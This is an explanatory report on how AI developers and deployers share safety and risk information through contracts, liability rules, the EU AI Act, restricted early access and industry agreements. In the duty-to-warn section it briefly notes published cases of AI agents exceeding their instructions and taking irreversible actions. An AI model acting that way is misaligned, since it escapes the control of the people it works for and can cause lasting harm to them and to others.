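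Neither agreement requires the developer to share the results of safety tests or tell a customer about failures at other companies. OpenAI comes closest by promising to provide its latest independent security audits once a year if a customer asks in writing. These audits cover OpenAI's security policies and controls, so the clinic company could use them to judge how well OpenAI protects its data but not whether a model confuses adults' and children's doses.

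Deployers also have few duties to report back. Anthropic's terms require a customer to answer reasonable questions about whether it is following the usage policy, but other feedback is voluntary. If nurses at a clinic corrected the same dangerous answer every week, neither agreement would specifically require the clinic company to tell the developer. Either developer could use such a report if the company chose to send one.

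Under OpenAI's warranty, the clinic company could have a claim if a feature did not work as the documentation stated. This gives OpenAI a reason to keep its documentation accurate but also vague, since specific statements make the warranty easier to breach. Anthropic offers its service "as is" and disclaims any warranty that outputs are accurate. Its terms also replace all other understandings about the service, so a salesperson's assurance about referral letters would not be binding unless both companies signed an amendment that included it.

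Both developers also leave it to the customer to judge whether a model's answers are suitable. Anthropic requires customers to warn their users that factual statements may be false. OpenAI's November 2026 terms state that its services are not intended for diagnosing or treating any health condition, and make customers responsible for the actions of agents they use. The clinic company can learn from these provisions who the developer wants to be responsible, but not how one model differs from another.

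A cap on liability can remove the benefit of a warranty. Suppose the fee of 30 in the reliability example covers a full year, and the developer falsely warrants that its model is reliable. With damages capped at 12 months' fees, the developer owes at most 30, so it breaks even at worst and still has no reason to be honest. If the model fails after three months, when the deployer has paid only 7.5, the developer owes even less. Both agreements also exclude lost profits in most cases, and those profits may be a large part of the deployer's loss.

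The exceptions to a liability cap matter most when a developer knew of a risk. OpenAI's cap does not apply to gross negligence or wilful misconduct, and a deployer could argue that knowingly hiding a serious fault was either. Anthropic's terms contain no such exception, and its cap applies, as far as the law permits, even if the party at fault knew that the loss could occur.

Both companies send disputes to arbitration, which is usually private. Other customers may therefore never hear that a developer concealed a fault, so a developer risks less damage to its reputation by concealing one. A large deployer can try to negotiate better terms. Article 25(4) of the EU's AI Act also requires written agreements between providers of high-risk systems and some of their suppliers.

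### Notice between companies that compete

OpenAI sets out its notice periods for retiring models in a separate policy. It had already promised at least six months' notice for generally available models when it gave users of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 only three. Even if a customer could show that this broke its contract, the exclusion of lost profits and the cap on damages would limit what it recovered. OpenAI says some customers may be able to keep using a retired model by paying for dedicated computing capacity.

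Deployers can plan more easily around a fixed retirement date. Microsoft, which hosts other developers' models, schedules each generally available model to retire 18 months after launch, and deployers can look up the date from the start. Microsoft can shorten the period if it finds a security or compliance problem.

A retirement policy does not protect a customer that the developer no longer wants to serve. Anthropic's standard terms let it end a contract for any reason with 30 days' notice. It can also suspend access in several situations, including an attack on its services or a legal ban, without liability for the consequences. OpenAI's May 2025 agreement lets either side end a contract early only for cause, such as a serious breach. But either can decline to renew with 30 days' notice, so a deployer's protection depends on the length of its contract.

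Companies that compete with their developer are especially at risk of losing access to its models. In August 2026, OpenAI gave notice that it would end access to its models for Cursor, whose AI code editor competes with OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. Six months' notice of model retirement would not have helped Cursor, because OpenAI was ending Cursor's access, not retiring the models. A deployer in this position needs a long fixed term, a longer notice period in its own contract, or a second developer whose model it has already tested.

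The developer has reasons to keep the notice period short, because a competing deployer can use the models until the last day and may spend that time preparing a replacement. But a sudden end to access could leave the deployer's customers without a tool in the middle of a project. Two competitors negotiating a notice period may give too little weight to those customers, just as they may undervalue outsiders' safety.

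Developers and customers could also disagree about what the terms allow a customer to build. Anthropic prohibits customers from using its services to build a competing product without approval. OpenAI's May 2025 agreement is narrower and mainly prohibits customers from using outputs to develop competing AI models. A deployer that tells its developer about plans for a new product may therefore give the developer a reason to object.

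### False statements and concealment

If a contract does not address the issue, a deployer may still have a claim for misrepresentation. In general, a company that makes a false statement of fact to win a contract may have to compensate a customer that reasonably relied on the statement. A false test score in a system card could qualify. A claim that a model is the developer's "safest yet" is probably too vague. An honest forecast that proves wrong is not normally a misrepresentation, but a forecast that the developer did not believe at the time could be.

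Silence is harder to challenge, because companies negotiating with each other usually have no general duty to reveal what they know. Anthropic's terms choose California law for customers outside the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK, where Irish law applies. In *LiMandri v. Judkins* (1997), a California appeals court described three situations in which a party to a transaction may have to speak even without a special relationship of trust:

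- it alone knows important facts that the other party does not;
- it actively conceals an important fact;
- it tells only part of the truth in a way that misleads.

A developer that reported five successful safety tests but left out a sixth that the model failed might have told a misleading half-truth. If that test was internal, the developer might also be the only party that knew about the failure. But the deployer would have to prove what the developer knew and that the information would have changed the deployer's decision. If the developer's terms told customers to run their own tests, it would be harder for the deployer to argue that it was right to rely on the developer's.

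Under California's Civil Code, a company cannot use a contract to escape responsibility for its own fraud or wilful injury to others. The state's Supreme Court held in *New England Country Foods v. VanLaw Food Products* (2025) that this rule also applies to clauses that only limit damages for wilful injury. The liability cap in Anthropic's terms would therefore probably not protect a developer that deliberately deceived a customer, though it might protect one that was merely careless.

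Governments can also act against misleading statements, even without a contract with the developer. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint et al., 2026) reports that California sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026. The state alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed and tested highly capable models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about its safety. These are allegations, but the case could help establish how accurate a developer's public safety statements have to be.

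### The duty to warn

Under US product liability law, a company can be liable without misrepresenting anything, because the lack of a reasonable warning about a foreseeable danger can itself make a product defective. It is less clear whether an AI model is a product. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims to proceed in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a case about a teenager who died by suicide after using a chatbot. One of the claims was against Google as the alleged supplier of a component. The ruling came before any trial, so it established only that such claims might succeed.

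Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts* on product liability, an influential summary of US law, a component supplier is liable for harm caused by a finished product only if the component itself was defective, or if the supplier took a substantial part in fitting it into the product and this made the product defective. Suppose a company builds a tool for clinics on a developer's model. The developer is more exposed to liability if the model gives dangerous medical answers than if the model is sound but the company connected it to the wrong patients' records. The developer's exposure might also increase if its engineers helped design the tool.

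Suppliers can sometimes defend themselves against liability by showing that they relied on a customer to pass on a warning, especially when they have no direct contact with the people who use the finished product. In *Webb v. Special Electric* (2016), the California Supreme Court set two conditions for this defence. The supplier must have warned its immediate customer, or sold to one it knew was aware or should have been aware of the specific danger. It must also have reasonably relied on that customer to warn the users. If courts applied this rule to AI, a developer could reduce its liability by giving a specific risk finding to a company that builds on its model.

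The rule could also encourage developers to warn about everything, using statements such as "any model may be wrong" that protect the developer more than they inform the deployer.

A warning can increase a deployer's liability, because the deployer can no longer claim that it was unaware of the danger. Blycha and colleagues argue that a deployer already knows or ought to know that AI agents can cause harm by exceeding their instructions and taking irreversible actions, because such incidents have been published. A deployer therefore gains little protection by avoiding its developer's findings if the same kind of failure is already public. But if a finding is not public, a deployer might prefer not to ask for it, particularly if acting on it would be expensive.

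### Claims by outsiders

A contract binds the companies that agree to it. A patient who has never dealt with the developer has not accepted its cap on damages or its arbitration clause. The developer and the clinic company cannot agree between themselves that the patient has no claim, but they can decide which of them will ultimately pay.

That decision still affects whether the developer is honest. Suppose outsiders in the reliability example could sue the developer for their loss of 80 and would win half the time. Hiding an unreliable model would then cost the developer 40 on average, which is more than its fee, so it would warn the deployer. But under OpenAI's May 2025 agreement, customers cover third-party claims related to their own applications, so the deployer would pay the 40 instead. The developer would again gain 30 from hiding the problem, and the deployer could no longer believe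 the developer.

The deployer would also become more cautious. It would lose 140 from an unreliable model and gain 100 from a reliable one, so it would deploy only if the probability that the model was reliable exceeded 140/240, or about 0.58. This is slightly above the 0.54 at which deployment starts to benefit society. A court might refuse to enforce the indemnity if the developer had knowingly hidden the fault, but the deployer would have to prove this.

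An indemnity also protects a developer only as far as the company that gave it can pay. If a small clinic company promised to cover the developer and then went bankrupt after a serious failure, the developer would still owe any damages a court had awarded against it. Developers therefore have some reason to care about their customers' insurance and finances. People outside the contract often hold the deployer responsible first, because its name is on the product. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), which Blycha and colleagues cite, a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible, rejecting its argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements.

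### The EU's revised Product Liability Directive

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, explicitly covers software, including AI. An injured person has to show that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that anyone was careless. The directive applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after December 9, 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to write it into national law. The 1985 directive still covers earlier products.

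Both the maker of a product and the maker of a defective component can be liable. Components include digital services that a product needs to perform one of its functions, so a model that the clinic tool uses through an API would probably qualify. The developer has a defence if the fault lies in the design of the clinic tool rather than in the model. If both companies are liable for the same harm, the injured person can claim the full amount from either. Neither can use a contract to limit what it owes that person.

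Courts judge a product by the safety people are entitled to expect. Blycha and colleagues point out that this judgment takes into account the product's reasonably foreseeable uses and its ability to keep learning or acquire new features after release. A developer that knows clinics use its model may therefore struggle to argue that medical use was unforeseeable, whatever its terms recommend.

The directive also gives injured people a way to obtain risk findings. If a person presents enough evidence to make a claim plausible, the company must disclose the relevant evidence it holds. The court limits disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate and can protect trade secrets. If the company fails to disclose the evidence, the court presumes that the product was defective unless the company proves otherwise.

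In the reliability example, these rules could change what the developer says before a sale. If outsiders had a 25% chance of recovering their loss of 80 from the developer, hiding an unreliable model would cost the developer 20 on average, less than the fee of 30. If access to the developer's test results raised that chance to 50%, the average cost would be 40, and the developer would rather warn the deployer. The developer's preference changes at 37.5%, where the average cost equals the fee. But if the deployer had agreed to indemnify the developer, the cost could still shift back to the deployer.

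Under the directive, a developer gains no defence by skipping a test that others knew how to run. The directive allows a defence if nobody could have discovered the fault with the scientific and technical knowledge available at the time, and this depends on the general state of knowledge, not on what the particular company knew. However, a developer that skipped the test would have fewer damaging documents to disclose.

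The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and some losses of property and data. It compensates only individuals, and discrimination alone is not grounds for a claim. A job applicant wrongly rejected by an AI tool would have to use other laws. The clinic company could not use the directive to recover its own lost business, and would still depend on its contract with the developer and the law of misrepresentation.

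## Channels, secrecy and early access

A developer that decides to share a risk finding also has to decide who should receive it. A public warning about a vulnerability, for example, would reach attackers as well as the clinic company. The more firms a finding passes through, the more likely it is to arrive incomplete or wrong.

### Public, private and third-party channels

A supplier can publish information, give it to one customer under a confidentiality agreement, or show it to a regulator or a trusted third party. Schnurr recommends using all three, depending on how sensitive the information is.

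Publishing takes the least work per customer, because thousands of deployers can read the same document. It suits general information, such as what a model is for and how it works. It also lets researchers and competitors dispute false claims. But competitors and attackers can read everything published.

Under a confidentiality agreement, a developer can share more sensitive results and tailor them to the customer. For example, the clinic company could ask how a model handles questions in Portuguese about medicines. Each exchange takes staff time, so large customers will probably get more answers than small ones. Outsiders can't check what the developer says, and a broadly worded agreement might stop the clinic company from warning the clinics that use its tool.

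Schnurr suggests sending the most sensitive material, such as internal procedures, data sources and some vulnerabilities, to a regulator or third party, so that the deployer receives assurance instead of details. In the reliability example, a trustworthy verdict would be enough, because the deployer only needs to know whether the model is reliable. A verdict would not help a company that has to decide which tools to disconnect.

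*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports similar views from a workshop of 22 experts. Participants favoured sharing broad conclusions widely and keeping detailed scenarios for trusted technical bodies. They wanted independent auditors to check developers' risk estimates, and thought an organisation should not sell services to a developer and later audit it.

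### Notices and requests

Developers can send information unasked or wait for a deployer to request it. Sending it unasked works better when the deployer can't know that something has changed, such as when a developer finds a new vulnerability. The developer then needs an up-to-date contact for every customer, and customers may stop reading the notices if too many don't concern them.

A request works better when the need arises from the deployer's own product. If the clinic tool gives a patient the wrong dose, the clinic company can ask about that failure, which the developer could not have anticipated. But Schnurr warns that broad or speculative requests could delay answers to urgent ones. He therefore recommends that contracts provide for both notices and requests.

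### Direct exchange or a chain of firms

The company that made a model may have no dealings with the company whose product uses it. Schnurr describes three situations in which this happens:

- **A system built on another system:** A company builds a hiring tool on Microsoft's Copilot, which uses an OpenAI model. The company has a contract with Microsoft but may have none with OpenAI.
- **A cloud service with added data:** A company fine-tunes a model on a cloud host, using data from a specialist supplier, and connects it to sources that change constantly. It may have a contract only with the host.
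- **An agent with outside services:** An agent combines several models and calls on search engines and other websites while it runs. The websites' owners may not know that the agent exists.

With direct exchange, the deployer would make a separate agreement with every supplier. A deployer whose agent used four models and six outside services would need ten agreements, plus one with the agent's maker. With a chain, the deployer would ask only the agent's maker, which would ask its own suppliers, and so on. Schnurr prefers the chain because it follows existing contracts and each firm knows its own suppliers best.

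The chain can also keep information from the developer, which may never learn that clinics rely on its model and so cannot warn them about medical failures. An intermediary that earns money from every model it hosts may be reluctant to pass on bad news about one of them.

### What firms lose in passing information on

*AI Supply Chains* (Hopkins, Cen and colleagues, 2025) studies how explanations of AI decisions degrade when the decision passes through a chain of models from different firms. In its example, an employer has to explain why its hiring tool rejected an applicant. One firm's model reads the résumé, another firm's model scores it, and the employer's model makes the recommendation. Each firm can examine only its own model, so the employer has to combine an explanation of its own model with the explanations it receives from the other firms.

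The explanations are lists of numbers that estimate how much a small change in each input would change the result. Suppose another year of experience raises a skills score by 2 points, and each of those points raises the hiring score by 3. Another year then raises the hiring score by 6 points. If both firms overestimate their own effect by 20%, the combined explanation gives 2.4 × 3.6 = 8.64, which is 44% too high. With three such firms, the error would be 73%.

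Real errors can also cancel out, so Hopkins and colleagues assume random errors that average zero. They prove that, in a straight chain of d firms, the expected squared error is at most

C^(d−1) × (the first firm's error) + (errors added along the way).

The constant C depends on the models and on how noisy the estimates are. When C is above 1, the limit on the error grows exponentially with the length of the chain.

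They also ran simulations with small neural networks and artificial data, and compared the combined explanations with those a single firm could produce with access to every model. The two became less alike as chains grew longer and as each model drew on more suppliers. An applicant who followed the combined explanation would also have to change more to get a different decision. A firm could avoid some of this error by testing its suppliers' models directly, but that can take hundreds or thousands of queries per model.

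These experiments measure mathematical explanations, not risk findings, but Hopkins and colleagues think their result is a reason for care with any information that firms pass on. Such losses could affect a deployer, as the reliability example shows. Suppose the developer honestly reports whether its model is reliable, but each intermediary mistakenly reverses the message 20% of the time.

| Intermediaries | Chance that the message is right | Deployer's expected gain | Expected welfare |
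|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 40 | 52 |
| 1 | 80% | 20 | 23.6 |
| 2 | 68% | 8 | 6.6 |
| 3 | 61% | 0.8 | −3.7 |
| 4 | 56% | 0 (declines) | 0 |

After a message has passed through three intermediaries, the deployer still does slightly better by following it, but the public would be better off if the deployer ignored it. A link to the developer's original document would prevent this kind of error, if the developer were willing to let every firm in the chain read it.

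### Reasons for secrecy

Developers have legitimate reasons to refuse to share information. Disclosure can help attackers and competitors, and it can give away trade secrets such as test methods and source code. Even the news that something is possible can be valuable. During the Second World War, an announcement that the Manhattan Project had achieved a nuclear chain reaction could have kept rival programmes from pursuing dead ends.

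The recipient may also take the information without paying. Suppose a developer has found a way to stop models from confusing adults' and children's doses. The clinic company cannot judge what the method is worth until it sees it, and by then it no longer needs to buy it. The economist Kenneth Arrow described this problem in the 1960s. A confidentiality agreement helps only if the developer can detect and prove a breach.

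Stephenson, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *NDAI*, propose making disclosure conditional on a deal. They rely on trusted execution environments, which are protected areas of a computer designed to keep their contents secret even from the machine's operator. A sale would work as follows:

1. The buyer and seller each load an AI agent into the protected area. The buyer gives its agent a maximum budget.
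2. The seller's agent shows the whole secret to the buyer's agent, and they negotiate a price.
3. If both accept, the system releases the secret to the buyer and the payment to the seller.
4. If either refuses, the system deletes everything.

Suppose the dosing method is worth 80 if the two companies use it together and 40 if the developer uses it alone. Without protection, the developer keeps the method to itself and earns 40. With the protected area, the agents split the extra 40 equally, so the developer gets 60 and the clinic company gets 20.

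Stephenson and colleagues acknowledge that attackers can break into such hardware. They suggest dividing the secret among several providers, so that a certain number would have to collude to steal it. This protects the secret only up to a certain value, which depends on how many providers must collude, the chance of detection and the penalty. A seller with a more valuable secret would reveal only part of it. The agents can also make mistakes, but the seller's right to refuse and the buyer's budget help limit the harm.

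A seller can instead use cryptography to prove one fact about a secret without revealing the rest, but buyers may not know which facts to ask about. Stephenson and colleagues give the hypothetical example of a buyer who wants a forklift and receives proof that a product can lift 10,000 pounds, without learning that the product is an elephant.

Their model concerns inventors and investors, and applying it to risk findings would raise further difficulties. A deployer whose agent walks away from a deal may guess that the finding was bad, and so get a warning without paying for it. The hardware keeps a test result secret but can't show that the result is true unless the agent can repeat the test inside it. Once a deal goes through, the hardware can't stop the buyer from leaking an attack method, so the proposal protects against appropriation much better than against misuse.

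### Who received restricted models early

Developers can also share a model with selected organisations before the public gets it. On April 7, 2026, Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave a group of companies access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The launch partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, Microsoft and Palo Alto Networks. Anthropic also gave access to over 40 more organisations that maintain critical software. It offered up to $100 million in usage credits for defensive security work and promised to share what it learned with the industry.

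Only organisations on an approved list could use Claude Mythos Preview through Bedrock, and AWS contacted them itself, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now offers Claude Mythos Preview (Gated Research Preview)* (2026). Anthropic later invited about 150 more organisations from over 15 countries, including utilities and healthcare providers. Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners* reports that each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements first. In *Expanding Project Glasswing*, Anthropic estimated that a major attack on most partners' software could affect more than 100 million people. A small clinic company would be unlikely to qualify, but it would benefit if partners fixed the software it uses.

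The US government soon had a large say in who got access. It rejected an earlier plan to add about 70 companies, partly because officials feared that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve both them and the government, according to The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access*. In June, the export order that took Claude Fable 5 offline also stopped the rollout of Mythos 5. Some Glasswing members kept the older preview, but the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, lost the access it had been offered. Techzine's *Small group of users retains access to Mythos* reports that the exact criteria for keeping access were unknown.

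On June 26, the government let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. The same day, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 Sol to customers that the government had approved. *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that OpenAI objected to making this kind of process the long-term default.

Public authorities also had unequal access to the model. The UK's AI Security Institute tested Mythos Preview and published its assessment within a week of the launch. Politico contacted eight national cybersecurity agencies in Europe. Only Germany's confirmed that it was discussing the model with Anthropic, and it had not been able to test it. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus* reports that AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio objected to companies, rather than regulators,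 deciding how to handle such risks. The events of June showed that government control could also leave foreign authorities without access.

### What a head start is worth to defenders

*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) models early access as a race between defenders and attackers. A defender has to find a flaw, then write, test and release a patch, which users take about nine weeks to install. An attacker has to find the flaw and build an exploit, or work out the flaw from the released patch. Each week, each side attempts one step, and a better AI model makes success more likely. The developer decides how many weeks defenders will have the new AI model before attackers get it.

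The estimated chances of success for Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview imply the following average times for a single flaw, ignoring attackers who copy from a patch.

| Who has Mythos Preview | Attacker has a working exploit | Defender releases a patch |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody (both use Opus 4.6) | 11.7 weeks | 13.2 weeks |
| Everyone | 7.1 weeks | 10.2 weeks |
| Defenders only | 11.7 weeks | 10.2 weeks |

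Giving the model to everyone speeds up both attackers and defenders but doubles the attackers' lead, from about 1.5 weeks to 3, while giving it only to defenders puts them ahead.

The full game has up to three flaws and lasts 48 weeks. With two flaws, the developer does best by giving defenders 24 weeks of exclusive access, which reduces the frequency of attacks by about a fifth compared with immediate public release. With one flaw, the best period is about 12 weeks. Both results depend on a cost of delay that Landolt and colleagues assumed because they could not take it from public data, and on the assumption that the developer counts defenders' losses as its own. A developer that gave those losses less weight would choose a shorter period, which Landolt and colleagues accept could be too short for society.

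The success rates are the weakest part of the evidence. Landolt and colleagues could not measure them, so they gave GPT-5.1 five roles, such as malware specialist and compliance officer, and asked each to estimate the rates from benchmark results and system cards. They then varied the estimates according to how much the roles' estimates differed, and early release remained the best choice in 80% to 95% of cases. But five roles played by one model can all make the same mistake, so the real uncertainty may be much larger.

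Jackson and colleagues warn that using language models to estimate cyber risk is circular, because the estimates come from the same type of system whose risks they are supposed to measure. The estimates can be coherent, but researchers have not yet shown that they are accurate. Defenders have more steps to complete than attackers, and this is a stronger reason to give them a head start than any particular estimate in weeks.

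A head start also requires keeping attackers out. Reuters' *Anthropic's Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users* relays a report that a few people in a private online forum got into Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it. They reportedly did not use it for cybersecurity, and Anthropic said it was investigating possible access through a supplier. There is also evidence that early access helps. Mozilla used it to find and fix 271 flaws in the Firefox browser, reportedly about ten times as many as with Opus 4.6.

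### Favoured customers

Early users gain more than protection. They learn what a coming model can do and can adapt their products before competitors have seen it. A developer could therefore charge for being first. Suppose a new model would earn a clinic company 100 if its only rival lacked it, but 40 if both had it. The developer could collect at most 80 by supplying both companies and 100 by supplying one. Clinics would have less choice and would probably pay more. (These figures are separate from the reliability example.)

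Project Glasswing's partners included direct competitors in cloud computing and security, so it was not exclusive in this sense. But smaller security companies outside the programme had to compete with firms that had the model. AWS was both a partner and a host, and it controlled its own customers' access to the model.

Competition law limits favouritism only in some cases. EU law prohibits a dominant company from disadvantaging some customers by treating equivalent customers differently, though a dominant developer could argue that security justified the difference. In the US, the Supreme Court held in *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004) that even a monopolist can usually choose whom it deals with. Both systems are stricter about competitors that exchange information such as future prices, because such exchanges can help them avoid competing.

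Early users could also trade on what they learn. A partner that saw an unreleased model do the work of a listed company's main product could bet against that company's shares. Under US law, someone who promises to keep information confidential and then secretly trades on it can commit fraud, even if they don't work for the company whose shares they trade. The Supreme Court accepted this theory in *United States v. O'Hagan* (1997), in which a lawyer had bought shares in a company that his firm's client planned to take over. A confidentiality agreement can therefore help establish the duty that makes such trading illegal. The information must also matter to investors, which may be hard to show for an early test result. A bank with early access has good reason to keep its security team's findings from its traders.

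### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

Developers have a separate channel for sharing information among themselves, a voluntary agreement that the members of the Frontier Model Forum signed in March 2025. It covers vulnerabilities, threats such as attempts to break into their models, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. The six participants are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

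The agreement restricts what recipients can do with the information. A member could use a rival's report of a new attack to test or protect its own model, but not to plan a competing product. These limits reduce the risk of appropriation, and the agreement's narrow scope excludes the prices and release dates that would worry competition authorities most. The Forum reports in *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* that members have exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of attacks on safeguards, and safety protocols. It says this has helped firms improve their models' safety, but gives no figures that an outsider could check.

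Members share because each can expect useful information in return. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), they will share less if they fear penalties, lawsuits or a loss of competitive advantage. The Forum therefore wants to keep voluntary sharing separate from compulsory incident reports to governments. Separating them would protect frank discussion, though it could let a company discuss a serious problem with its rivals before the public hears of it.

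The agreement includes deployers only if they are also members. Amazon and Microsoft, which host models for many other companies, take part, but a clinic company that uses their services does not. The Forum plans to extend the agreement to other frontier developers first. Deployers could contribute to a similar scheme by reporting the failures they see in daily use.

Participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop suggested a neutral body modelled on NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, which collects reports from people who might hesitate to go to the regulator. They also wanted legal protection for people who disclose a risk before it is fixed. Through such a body, the clinic company could report a dangerous answer without identifying itself to competitors, and learn whether other deployers had seen the same failure.

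## What the law requires developers to tell deployers

The standard contracts of Anthropic and OpenAI do not require either company to share its safety results with customers, but the EU's AI Act gives companies that build on a model a right to some information about it. In the United States, Colorado will have a narrower rule from January 2027, while California and New York require developers to disclose information mainly to the public and the state government.

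The AI Act has its own names for the companies involved. A company that integrates a general-purpose model into an AI system it supplies is a "downstream provider", and an organisation that uses the finished system is a "deployer". The clinic company would be a downstream provider and the clinics would be its deployers.

### Article 53 and Annex XII

Article 53(1)(b) covers general-purpose models whatever products they end up in. According to the text in the European Commission's *Article 53*, a developer must prepare information for companies that intend to build on its model, keep it up to date and make it available to them. The information has to pass two tests:

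1. It gives those companies a good understanding of the model's capabilities and limitations, and enables them to meet their own duties under the Act.
2. It contains at least the items in Annex XII.

The list in the European Commission's *Annex XII* covers:

- the model's intended tasks and the kinds of AI system it can go into;
- its acceptable use policy and licence;
- its release date and methods of distribution;
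- how it works with outside hardware and software, including relevant software versions;
- its architecture and number of parameters;
- the type, format and maximum size of its inputs and outputs;
- the tools, infrastructure and instructions a company needs to integrate it;
- the type and origin of the data for training, testing and validation, and how the developer curated it.

The list does not include test results, error rates or known failures. The clinic company could receive every item on it and still not know that a model confuses doses for adults and children. In the reliability example, a developer could complete the list truthfully whether or not its model was reliable, so the deployer would still put the probability at 0.4 and decline. The clinic company would have to rely on the broader requirement for a good understanding of the model's limitations.

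Both tests are subject to the protection of intellectual property, confidential business information and trade secrets. Article 53 sets no rule for weighing a trade secret against a customer's need to know, so in practice the developer first decides what to disclose. The Act also requires recipients to keep the information confidential, which weakens the developer's case for refusing, but a recipient that competes with the developer could still learn something useful from it.

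Article 53 exempts developers of open-source models if they publish the model's weights, its architecture and information on its use, and if their licence lets anyone use, change and distribute it. The exemption does not apply to models with "systemic risk", a category for the most capable models, so a frontier developer cannot qualify for it by making its model open source.

### The Code of Practice's form

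Developers can use a voluntary Code of Practice to show that they comply with Article 53. Oliver and Bommasani's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Transparency Chapter* includes a form with separate columns for downstream providers, national authorities and the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models. The table shows who receives some of the main items.

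| Item | AI Office | National authorities | Downstream providers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended or prohibited uses | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| General type of architecture | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Main design features of the model, with reasons | Yes | Yes | No |
| Number of parameters | Exact figure | Range | Range |
| Hardware and software needed to use the model | No | No | Yes |
| Stages of training and reasons for main choices | Yes | Yes | No |
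| Type and general source of data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Energy used for training | Yes | Yes | No |

Developers should give downstream providers the information intended for them without waiting for a request. The AI Office gets the information intended for it only on request, and it can request only what it strictly needs for a stated purpose.

The answers can be short. The form recommends 20 words for the architecture and 200 for the intended uses. Downstream providers do not receive the longest recommended answer on training, at 400 words. They also get only a range for the number of parameters, although Annex XII includes the number itself.

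A downstream provider's right to request more information may be more useful than the form. Developers that sign this chapter promise to answer these requests if the provider needs the information to understand the model's relevant capabilities and limitations and to comply with the Act. They have to answer within a reasonable time, and no later than 14 days after the request except in exceptional circumstances. The clinic company could ask how a model handles children's doses, though the developer could still refuse to reveal a trade secret.

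Fourteen days can be too long to wait for an answer about a harmful update, because OpenAI's terms give a customer five business days to decide whether to leave.

Signatories must also keep old versions of their documentation for ten years after a model's release. In a dispute, these records could help show what a developer told its customers.

The Code binds only developers that sign it. In 2025, Meta declined to sign, and xAI signed only the separate chapter on safety and security. Article 53 still applies to developers that don't sign, but they have to show the Commission in some other way that they comply, and their customers cannot rely on the 14-day limit.

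### Article 25 and high-risk products

Article 25 adds duties when a product is high-risk, a category that includes many AI systems for recruitment, education and lending. A clinic tool that only books appointments would probably not be high-risk, so its maker would have to rely on Article 53.

Article 25(2) deals with companies that turn someone else's AI system into a high-risk one. For example, a software company might adapt a general chatbot to rank job applicants. The software company then takes on the duties of a high-risk system's provider, and the chatbot's original supplier has to help it comply. The 2026 amendments, marked in the European Commission's *Article 25*, state that this help includes, where relevant:

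- technical documentation sufficient to assess compliance;
- known limitations and failure modes;
- targeted access for testing and validation.

This list is much closer than Annex XII to what a careful company would want. But the original supplier does not have to provide any of this if it has clearly specified that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one, and a sentence in its terms might be enough to do that. Article 25(2) also concerns AI systems, such as a finished chatbot, so it does not directly help a company that builds its own product on a model it accesses through an API.

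That company can turn to Article 25(4). It requires the maker of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with any third party that supplies an AI system, model, tool, service, component or process for that system. The agreement must specify the information, capabilities, technical access and other assistance the maker needs to comply fully with the Act, based on the "generally acknowledged state of the art". The amended text names AI models explicitly, which makes it harder for a developer to argue that the rule does not cover its models.

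Suppliers of free, open-source tools and components do not need an agreement unless they are supplying a general-purpose model. So the developer of a less capable open model could be exempt from Annex XII but still need a written agreement when someone builds a recruitment tool on its model.

Article 25(5) protects trade secrets in connection with paragraphs 2 and 3 but does not mention paragraph 4. Schnurr relies instead on Recital 88, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, for the view that suppliers need not compromise their trade secrets.

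### Suppliers with no direct contract

Article 25(4) is hardest to apply when the maker of the high-risk system has a contract with a cloud host but not with the developer. It covers any third party that supplies a model for use in the system, which could include the developer. However, the developer and the maker cannot sign an agreement if neither knows about the other.

Schnurr argues that the duty should apply only to suppliers that have a direct contract with the maker concerning the high-risk system. He points to Recital 88, which refers to parts that the maker itself incorporates. He thinks a broader reading would extend rules meant for high-risk products to ordinary digital services, including websites that an agent happens to consult. Some suppliers might then refuse to serve makers of high-risk products.

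The weakness of Schnurr's reading is that a developer could avoid the duty by selling through a host. The host would owe the information but might not have it, and Schnurr accepts that Article 25(4) largely does not address whether the host can demand it from the developer. Whether it can would depend on the contract between the host and the developer, which the maker cannot see or change. Microsoft, which hosts other developers' models, is among the companies that supported the project behind his paper.

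Schnurr would also let suppliers rule out high-risk uses in their terms, as Article 25(2) does. But a supplier contracted for the recruitment tool could not rely on such a term if its conduct, such as marketing its model for recruitment, or the circumstances showed that it knew of and accepted that use. He also proposes that the more a component affects the product's risks, the more its supplier should have to explain when asked for information. By that standard, the developer of a model that scores applicants would have to explain far more than the supplier of a tool that converts their CVs to plain text.

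Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) argue in *Regulating AI Agents* that AI agents widen the existing information gaps between the companies that supply models, those that build systems and those that use them. The paper concludes that disclosure duties do not solve the problem of responsibility being spread across many companies.

### Dates, fines and model contracts

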